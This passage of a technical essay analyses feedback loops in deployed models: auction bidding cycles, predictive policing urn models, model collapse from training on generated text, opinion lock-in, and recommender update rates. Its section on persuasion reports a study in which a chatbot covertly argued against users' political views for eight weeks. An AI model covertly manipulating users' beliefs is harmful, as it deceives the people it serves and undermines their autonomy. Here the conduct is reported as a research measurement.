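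The theorem also assumes that outcomes move against predictions. In slides about the paper, Piliouras and Yu suggest traffic prediction, credit scoring and predictive policing as applications. Traffic fits this assumption well, but credit scoring may not, because its gain can be positive. If it is, adding banks would push the loop towards a runaway instead of chaos.

### Telling the causes apart

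Since slowing the learner works in every case, it can't reveal which cause is responsible. Other changes can:

| Cause | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Similar speeds | make the learner much faster | swings stop |
| Fatigue | make the learner much faster | jumps become sharper |
| Delay | use more recent data | swings weaken or stop |
| Large steps | replace each update with several smaller ones over the same time | swings weaken or stop |

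To make the learner faster, an operator should update more often and keep the steps small, since larger steps could also cause overshoot. Splitting each update into smaller, more frequent ones leaves the learner's speed per hour unchanged, so it has little effect on swings caused by similar speeds, fatigue or delay.

The period of an oscillation can also help identify its cause. Overshoot from large steps often reverses direction with each update, so its period changes with the retraining interval. Swings caused by a delay have a period of about four times the delay when they neither grow nor shrink.

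### Cycles in deployed systems

The evidence that deployed prediction models oscillate for these reasons comes mainly from equations and simulations. The clearest measured cycles come from automated systems that follow simpler rules.

In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied a year of bids from 2002 and 2003 in the 1,000 largest keyword markets of Overture, a company that sold ads next to search results. Advertisers paid what they bid for each click, and many used software that adjusted their bids automatically. If a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, they outbid each other a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The first then drops to the minimum of $0.05 and takes second place, the other cuts its bid to $0.06, and the climb starts again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords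 most of the time. They estimate that an auction designed to encourage truthful bids would have raised Overture's revenue from popular keywords by at least 7%.

The sawtooth occurs because an advertiser's best bid jumps when its rival's bid passes a certain level, so no pair of bids is stable. This cause is closer to that of the example that alternates between 0 and 1, even though the sawtooth looks like a relaxation oscillation.

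Large steps in routing caused congestion on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Phelps-Goodman (2004), summarizing a paper by Khanna and Zinky, explains that the network chose routes according to recent average load. When one link became congested, a single update could move all its traffic elsewhere and congest another. The engineers fixed this by smoothing the load measurements and limiting their range.

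Some cycles are deliberate. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes repricing tools for online shops that regularly raise prices to try to get competitors to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, this eventually raised prices by 11.4%. Price cycles were relatively rare, though, even among products where at least one seller used such a tool.

Chaos is harder to recognise because it can look like random noise. One possible example is the transaction fee on the Ethereum blockchain, which rises automatically when a block of transactions is larger than a target size and falls when it is smaller. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) shows that the fee can settle or, in extreme conditions, become chaotic, depending on how strongly it adjusts. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues,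 2022) proves that the average block size stays close to the target even if the fee is chaotic.

An operator who monitors only averages can miss a cycle. In the commuter model, the long-run average of x is exactly b, whether traffic settles, alternates or is chaotic. The operator can detect the problem from travel costs, which exceed the minimum by an amount proportional to the variance of x.

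## Drift, path dependence and self-confirming data

An oscillating loop is pulled back even if it overshoots. A loop without that pull can drift, as the running example does at a gain of 1. If it instead settles somewhere that depends on its starting point or on early chance events, it is path dependent. A single run of a path-dependent loop may look like ordinary convergence, so the table compares many runs that start from the same state with different random noise.

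| Behaviour | After a small disturbance | Many runs from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convergence | returns to the fixed point | end in the same place |
| Oscillation | swings back past the fixed point | swing around the same place |
| Drift | stays where the disturbance left it | spread further and further apart |
| Path dependence | may end somewhere else, especially if the disturbance came early | settle in different places |

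### Directions that the data don't constrain

Suppose a learner takes steps of size 0.01 and each update carries independent noise of typical size 1. Without feedback, the parameter hovers about 0.07 from its best value in a direction that the data constrain, however long the learner runs. It typically moves by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 over 10,000 updates in a direction that the data don't constrain.

Neural networks have many such directions, because different parameters can give the same outputs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a small network that keeps training after reaching the lowest possible loss. Its parameters fluctuate around the set of best solutions and drift randomly along it. The outputs stay accurate while the network's internal representation of each input slowly rotates.

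In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) found similar drift in four kinds of network. Much of the noise came from inputs the network had learned to ignore, and the drift was faster when these inputs varied more. The variance added per update is proportional to η², where η is the step size, if the noise acts directly along the set of solutions, and to η³ if it acts only when the network is slightly off that set. If the operator halves the step size, the same spread therefore takes four times as many updates in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

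This drift does little harm if users see only the outputs. A feedback gain of 1 is more serious, because the data then confirm whatever the model predicts.

### Pólya's urn

The standard example of path dependence is George Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After two draws, the urn contains one, two or three red balls with probability ⅓ each, and after any number of draws every possible number of red balls is equally likely. The share of red balls always settles, but its final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

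If the urn holds N balls and s is the share of red, each draw changes s as follows, where the draw counts as 1 for red and 0 for black:

s ← s + (draw − s)/(N + 1)

The urn follows the learner's update from the running example, with a shrinking step of 1/(N + 1). The average draw equals s, so the gain is 1 and a is 0. Early draws matter most because their steps are the largest. The first ten draws account for 83% of the variance in the final share, and the first 100 for 98%. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour typically ends within about 0.035 of an even split, so path dependence is strongest in systems that start with little data.

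If the step size is instead constant, with each new draw getting a weight of 0.01, s drifts until the urn is almost all one colour. The expected value of s(1 − s), which measures how mixed the urn is, halves about every 6,900 draws. Similar self-reinforcement can concentrate popularity in recommender systems and lock in opinions in language models that learn from earlier models' text.

### Oakland's drug records

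Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur. One well-known program, PredPol, uses a method from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place, much as an earthquake raises the forecast for aftershocks. Police then patrol the places with the highest forecasts. If they record more crime where they patrol, the forecasts help produce the data that supports them.

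*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this possibility with drug crime in Oakland, California. Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

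That result reproduces a bias in the records and involves no feedback loop. Lum and Isaac added a loop by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and feeding the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas then grew. Since no area's records rise by more than 20%, the simulation shows that the forecasts can reinforce themselves, but not that they grow without limit.

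Critics pointed out that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group) that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the survey estimates, because extra discoveries would distort even a representative set of records. Isaac and Lum explain in *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* (The Appeal) that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, which is harder to find for other crimes. They add that Oakland budgeted $158,400 for PredPol, but its police cancelled the contract.

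### Patrols as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols as draws from an urn. Each day, one officer draws a ball to decide which of two areas to visit. If the officer finds a crime there, a ball for that area is added to the urn, but crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

If a visit is equally likely to find a crime in either area, patrols follow Pólya's urn, except that a visit that finds no crime leaves the urn unchanged. When the urn starts with one ball for each area, the long-run share of patrols in the first area could be anything between 0 and 1, even though the areas are identical.

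If a visit is even slightly more likely to find a crime in one area than in the other, that area eventually gets all the patrols. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, an even split of patrols means B produces 11 of every 21 new balls. B's share of patrols therefore rises, which raises its share of new balls further. Ensign and colleagues define the right allocation as one that matches each area's share of crime, which would send 52.4% of patrols to B.

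But this concentration can be extremely slow. The number of A's balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of B's. If each starts with 100 balls, B's count must multiply by 2¹¹, or 2,048, before it is twice A's, which would take about 8,000 years at one patrol a day. Over any realistic period, the initial records and chance would matter more than the difference in crime.

Patrols converge on one area faster when the areas' incident rates differ more, when there are more patrols and when the model's memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, in an urn model that removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day. The patrols converged on the area with the higher rate, although its correct share, in proportion to incidents, was only 56.7%.

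Crimes that residents report can enter the records no matter where the officer is, so they move the patrols back towards the correct split. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the areas with rates of 10% and 11%.

| Weight on reported crime | Long-run share of patrols in area B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reported crime weakens the feedback but does not remove it. When the areas are this similar, though, even a modest weight on reports removes most of the distortion. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, the area with the higher rate gets 73% of patrols instead of 67%.

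### Correcting for where patrols go

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit the area. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the operator ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. A gains balls at 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, and B at 0.1 × 0.9 times its own. These two factors are equal for any split of patrols, so the new balls reflect the crime rates. For two areas with the same crime rate, the correction reduces the gain from 1 to 0.

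In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn approached the right split. The correction changes only the input data, so Ensign and colleagues could also apply it to PredPol without altering the program. PredPol's forecasts had varied wildly from run to run, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right split.

The correction requires records of which crimes officers discovered themselves. It also assumes that discoveries and reports are proportional to the true crime rate. If officers search harder in one area, or its residents report less, the corrected model will learn that bias.

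### Evidence from deployed systems

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most real systems learn mainly from crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback loop would then send patrols towards places where residents call the police. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but figures from another paper support their point. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. If 6% of the records came from patrols, the urn model would send about 52.5% of patrols to B, almost exactly the correct share.

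But reported crime has its own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. This bias doesn't depend on feedback, and discarding data on crimes discovered by police doesn't remove it.

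Brantingham and colleagues also analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. But the trial provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because both kinds of day occurred in the same divisions and added to the same records, so any distortion that built up would have carried over from one to the other.

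Semsar and colleagues looked for the feedback loop by simulating 300 days of patrols with Baltimore's crime records. PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings they tried. Patrols also became less even in six settings under an older method, which sends police wherever crimes clustered in the past month, so the problem is not specific to newer software. On average, PredPol's patrols were more even than the older method's.

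The direction of the shift depended on which crimes PredPol used. With all crimes, patrols moved towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and with only aggravated assaults, they moved towards Black ones. The shifts sometimes weakened or reversed as the real pattern of crime changed. The simulation assumes that all crime is recorded and ignores any effect of patrols on crime.

The Markup, a news outlet, later analysed predictions that PredPol had delivered to police and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could produce these differences, but so could old biases in the records or real differences in crime. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Oakland banned predictive policing in 2021.

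### Users who stay and users who leave

A model can also confirm itself by changing who produces its data. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies populations in which groups that get accurate predictions grow, for example because satisfied users invite their friends, while others shrink.

Suppose an operator can choose between two models. The first is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% for group B, and the second has these rates reversed. The operator deploys whichever is more accurate overall, so the larger group gets the model that suits it and grows. Whichever group starts with 51% of users eventually has nearly all of them. Overall accuracy rises from about 80% to 90% without any improvement in the model.

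Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this pattern is general. If the operator trains only once, the group the model serves best takes over. If the operator keeps retraining and always finds the most accurate model, several groups may be in balance, but even the smallest disturbance drives some out.

The proof uses the fact that any fixed model's overall accuracy changes linearly with the mix of groups. The best achievable accuracy is the highest of these straight lines at each mix, so it forms a bowl that is highest at the edges, where only one group remains. As better-served groups grow, the population moves up the bowl towards an edge. With two groups, retraining doesn't change which one survives, because the growing group's advantage never shrinks.

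Groups can coexist stably if growth makes a group relatively worse served. Saig and Rosenfeld show that imperfect training can have this effect:

- **Substitute losses.** Learners usually minimise a loss that is easier to handle than the error rate. This can bias the model against whichever class is rarer in its data. If the rare class in one group is the common class in the other, the biases cancel when the groups mix.
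- **Memorisation.** A model that memorises its training data also memorises wrong labels. If each group's wrong labels are in its own most common class, a model trained on one group serves the other better.

Training on a small sample can also make predictions most accurate for a mixed population, but in Saig and Rosenfeld's example that mix is unstable.

Experiments with simulated populations tested these ideas on image recognition. In one, one group supplied ordinary photos and the other supplied mirror images. Accuracy was 93.5% with an equal mix and 92.6% with either group alone, yet the mix was unstable. In another, a network memorised handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels, and the groups coexisted stably at 80.4% accuracy. Real users also stay or leave for reasons other than accuracy, and the theory doesn't predict how quickly a group would disappear.

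An operator who knows the balanced mix can stabilise it by training as if the population had moved the other way. For example, if the balance is 50:50 and A has grown to 60%, the operator reweights the data as if A made up 40%. This stabilised the equal mix in a simulation with the photo data, but it can make the model less accurate for current users when the mix is away from the balance.

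## Language models trained on text and opinions that earlier models shaped

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and developers train it largely on web pages. People then use the model to write new pages, some of which end up in the training data of later models. Discussions with the model can also change people's opinions, which later models may learn from too. The written record and public opinion are therefore environments that successive models can change.

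The written record changes slowly because old pages stay online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the part of the web that automated crawlers can collect. It estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of such pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. It ranges from 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites to 27.5% on small sites with few links.

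### Refitting a model to its own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. They called the resulting decline model collapse. Models first lose the tails of the original data, meaning rare words, facts and styles. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

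In the simplest case, each model is a Gaussian distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 numbers drawn from the previous model. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. If the distances were measured from the true mean, this average would equal the true variance σ² in expectation. Using the sample mean lowers the average by the squared difference between the two means, which is σ²/100 in expectation. Each generation therefore keeps 99% of the expected variance, and after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains.

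Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. However, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance with the correction and about 13% without it. A few corrected runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%.

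The mean drifts too, because this loop has a gain of 1 and a = 0. Where it ends up varies randomly between runs, as in Pólya's urn. With maximum likelihood, it typically ends up one original standard deviation from where it started, whatever the sample size.

Larger samples slow the collapse in proportion to their size. Suresh and colleagues show that a word's survival depends on how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. The chance is about 82% for a word that occurred ten times, and a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive.

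Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles gave a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained only on their predecessors' output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, perplexity rose only slightly.

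### Replacing old data or adding to it

These experiments discard most or all of the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding each generation's output to it. They used linear regression, where earlier researchers had already worked out the error when new data replaces old. The table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

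| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, in amounts that grow each generation | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its random error moves the model only 1/n as far as it would if the batch replaced all earlier data, and the squares of these steps have a finite sum. In effect, the learner takes steps of size 1/n, while replacement is a full refit with a step size of 1. Accumulation stops the drift by reducing the influence of each new generation, but it doesn't restore a pull towards the truth.

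Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Loss on test stories rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. In models that generate pictures of faces, loss rose slowly even under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The theorem also assumes that each model's errors are random. Suppose instead that every model's output is off by the same amount b in the same direction, for example because it slightly overuses common phrases. After 100 generations, replacement has moved the model by 99b. Accumulation has moved it by only about 4b, but this distance keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. This may help explain why researchers disagree over whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it, a dispute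 summarised in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025).

The dispute is also partly about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, 100 batches of natural data would cut the error to a hundredth of the first model's. After 100 generations, the accumulating model's error is about 160 times that, because the synthetic batches added no information about the world. The model has therefore collapsed by the second definition, though not by the first.

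*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. The importance of this result also depends on how much error remains when improvement stops. For example, if a share s of the data is off by b, an estimated average keeps an error of sb however much data the developer collects. When s is 0.1%, the remaining squared error is a millionth of b².

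### Which case real training resembles

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because older text stays on the internet after a model is trained. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for its third. Developers train on a selection from the accumulated text. Experiments suggest that the loss levels off when they do, though in 2025 there was no proof of this. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material, but they expect no catastrophic decline in average performance.

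*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the guarantee for accumulation beyond linear regression. Under standard statistical assumptions, and with enough data in each generation, models avoid collapse even if the share of real data tends to zero. Without those assumptions, the paper constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Real training also includes new human text, which the regression example lacks. Suppose that a quarter of each new training set is output from the last model and the rest is fresh human writing, with no old data kept. The gain is then 0.25 instead of 1. Random errors raise the mean squared error by only about 7%, and a repeated bias of b moves the model by at most b/3. A steady supply of human text therefore protects a model even when each training set replaces the last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports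 that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round of training includes too little fresh real data.

The 24% that Visokay and colleagues measured is the share of pages that contain any machine-written or machine-edited text, so it is not itself a gain. People also choose which outputs to publish, and their choices can add information that the model lacked. Developers can add such information on purpose. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong labeller supplies verified answers to machine-written questions, and each new model starts from the same base model instead of from its predecessor.

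Filtering out machine-made text is harder. Some website owners run tools that serve nonsense to crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces where it goes. Two web crawls from 2025 captured 36 pages from one such tool. Only one of those pages was among the 443 million documents that FineWeb, a public training set, took from the crawls, but FineWeb's language filter rated that page's gibberish as English with 98.5% confidence. Filters for computer code did worse. One let through 93.6% of the output of a tool that plants faulty code, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of it.

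Filtering training data may matter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computation, removing low-quality pages appears to make no difference. But the pages in that study date from before 2023 and probably contain little machine-written text, so the result may not hold for today's web.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Models might also narrow the range of people's opinions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. The population could then settle on a false belief and keep it despite contrary evidence.

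Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. Everyone receives a new noisy measurement in each round. Users combine their own measurements with the AI's current belief, and the AI combines its measurements with the users' beliefs. Beliefs held with more confidence get more weight. The AI multiplies the weight of each user's belief by λ₁, and users multiply the weight of the AI's belief by λ₂.

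Users mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of their own beliefs. If one user makes a measurement, the AI adds λ₁ copies of it to its own evidence, and each of the N − 1 users then adds λ₁λ₂ copies to theirs. After two rounds, the users together hold (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ extra copies of that single measurement.

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, beliefs still converge to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the copies multiply faster than new measurements arrive, and beliefs converge to a wrong value with probability 1. With 100 users, this happens when λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed about 0.1.

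The error in the final belief depends on how far the system is above the threshold. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.1, each round's measurements count about half as much as those from 15 rounds earlier. The final belief may then be quite accurate, roughly as accurate as 40 rounds of evidence would allow, but confidence in it grows without limit. With 100 users and full trust on both sides, the final belief depends almost entirely on the first round or two of measurements.

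The threshold also depends on how the AI combines beliefs. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the AI simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1 for any number of users, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

### Simulated users and real conversations

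Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions and the people revised their own. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

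On one topic, the average opinion rose from about 0.5, the middle of the scale, to around 0.9. Averaging alone would have left it near 0.5, so the language model probably also shifted opinions upward. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topics, which is the main thing that could have pulled their opinions back. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include such evidence.

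Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers suggest that some users may have learned to use the models for a wider range of purposes.

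They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Most other measures showed the same pattern at the first two switches, but at the third, several changes were not statistically significant and one was upwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures were lower after updates, but only two of the differences were significant. The main results give the direction and significance of the changes but not their size, so they don't show whether the losses were large enough to matter.

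These results are also weak evidence for a loop. A new version can change what users write because it answers differently, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why diversity fell at the updates.

### Do users treat the model as independent evidence?

Some experiments suggest that people do see AI as a neutral party. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes studies in which people were more open to an opposing political message, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had written it. This supports the assumption that people trust AI, but it also means a model could weaken a shared belief by presenting the other side.

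Lock-in also requires people to become more confident in what they already believe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this by instructing a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could increase it.

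### How far users move

In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) found that political conversations with chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But such experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

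| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But this lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole difference. Adjusting for people who never received the arguments only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, yet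 their opinions shifted no more. Brief remarks in a conversation about something else may persuade less than a full discussion.

### The strength of the loop through opinion

These measurements allow a rough estimate of the feedback gain, κ. If the chatbot argued for a position two points away from the user's on the five-point scale, eight weeks of covert persuasion closed about 2.5% of the gap, and the open conversation closed about 25%. If the next model copied average opinion exactly, and users moved no further, κ would be 0.025 or 0.25. The loop would then amplify an outside change in opinion by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), which is 1.03 or 1.33. Both gains are well below 1, the level at which the feedback would run away.

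In Qiu and colleagues' model, a user who is as confident as the AI closes a share λ₂/(1 + λ₂) of the gap. Closing 25% of the gap corresponds to λ₂ = 0.33, which is well below the threshold of 1 for an AI that averages its users but far above the threshold for an AI that counts each of 100 users as fully independent evidence. The weight that training gives each user therefore matters as much as how easily users change their minds.

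Eight weeks may also be too short to distinguish a weak response from a slow one. If users would eventually adopt the model's position fully, but closed 2.5% of the remaining gap every eight weeks, they would take about four years to get halfway. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew over time, but their weekly estimates were too imprecise to rule out slow growth. The effect was about three times as large among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. This suggests that the effect fades, but these people may have differed from other users in other ways.

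Fading would limit the effect of repeated conversations. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. If its effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, a user who had one openly persuasive conversation every three weeks would level off at about 45% of the gap, measured just after each conversation. The gain would still be below 1.

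The gain may be higher on subjects where people have few other sources, and none of these estimates covers a model that argues for the same position on many subjects for years. But users can also react against a model's influence. Those who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to rate it as biased, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

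## Recommender systems and changing tastes

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs, products or posts each user sees from a catalogue too large to browse. It can respond to a click within minutes, while public opinion and the written record take months or years to change. Its recommendations affect what people click next, and may affect what they enjoy and what others produce for them.

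### One turn of the loop

A recommender system ranks its catalogue for each user. Many systems describe the user by a list of numbers θ and each item by another list q, whose entries might measure how much comedy or violence a film contains. The item's score is θ·q, the sum of the products of matching entries. The user sees the highest-scoring items and clicks on some of them, and the system then adjusts θ to fit the clicks.

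Ranking changes what people click even if their tastes stay the same, because people tend to choose from the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this effect by giving the nth item a weight of n^(−0.8). Under that rule, a user chooses the tenth item over the first only if they value it more than 6.3 times as highly. A system that treats every click as evidence of taste therefore learns partly from its own ranking.

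Tastes change more slowly than clicks. Repeated exposure to a genre may make someone like it more or tire of it. The catalogue probably changes more slowly still, as creators produce more of whatever gets attention. Chaney and colleagues point out that Amazon and Netflix already use their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce.

### How often recommenders update

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to learn from users' reactions in close to real time. The model trains first on stored data, then on a live stream that matches each recommendation with what the user did. Some matches take days because people may buy a product long after seeing it. ByteDance trains a separate copy of the model and regularly transfers its new parameters to the copy that serves users.

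Most of the model consists of embeddings, a separate list of numbers for each user, item or other feature. ByteDance sends recently changed embeddings to the live model about once a minute. The neural network weights that all users share change more slowly, so ByteDance sends those only once a day.

Liu and colleagues tested different intervals using a week of click data from online ads. They trained a model on the first five days and let it keep learning through the last two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

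| Interval between updates | AUC with continued learning | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 percentage points, but shortening it further to 30 minutes added only 0.02. The clicks in this test came from an old log, so the model could not influence them. The gains therefore show how quickly advertising data change for reasons other than the model. ByteDance also ran a live test on one of its advertising models, in which continued learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Users could react to the model in that test, but AUC measures only how well the model predicts their behavior. As the earlier calculation for fast learners showed, prediction error can stay small while tastes move further and further from where they began.

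Farina and Perdomo more recently remarked that a large platform might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. The same platform could also make updates every minute, if it refreshes the embeddings constantly and replaces the whole model every week or two.

The interval is also a poor measure of how far each update moves the model. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, retrained three algorithms on two years of book reviews after relabelling half of the second year's books as new ones. They measured how often a book the user had liked appeared in the top 20 recommendations. On second-year data, retraining raised this hit rate by 0.28 for the two algorithms that compress tastes into short lists of numbers, but by only 0.18 for the one that compares users directly. These preliminary results suggest that two platforms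 with the same retraining schedule can have quite different update rates.

Even so, the recommender probably changes faster than users' tastes in most cases. If tastes took a month to move halfway to a new settled state, a system that updated every minute would update about 43,000 times in that month. Its estimate θ could then stay close to the user's current taste x, and the gain κ would determine whether tastes settle. The main models of changing tastes differ in their assumptions about how users respond.

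### Interest that reinforces itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* includes a linear model in which each showing of an item changes a user's interest in it from x to (1 + k)x + b. If k is positive, each showing multiplies the distance between x and the fixed point by 1 + k. The running example takes this form when the recommender tracks x exactly. In that case, k = r(κ − 1), which is positive whenever the gain κ is above 1.

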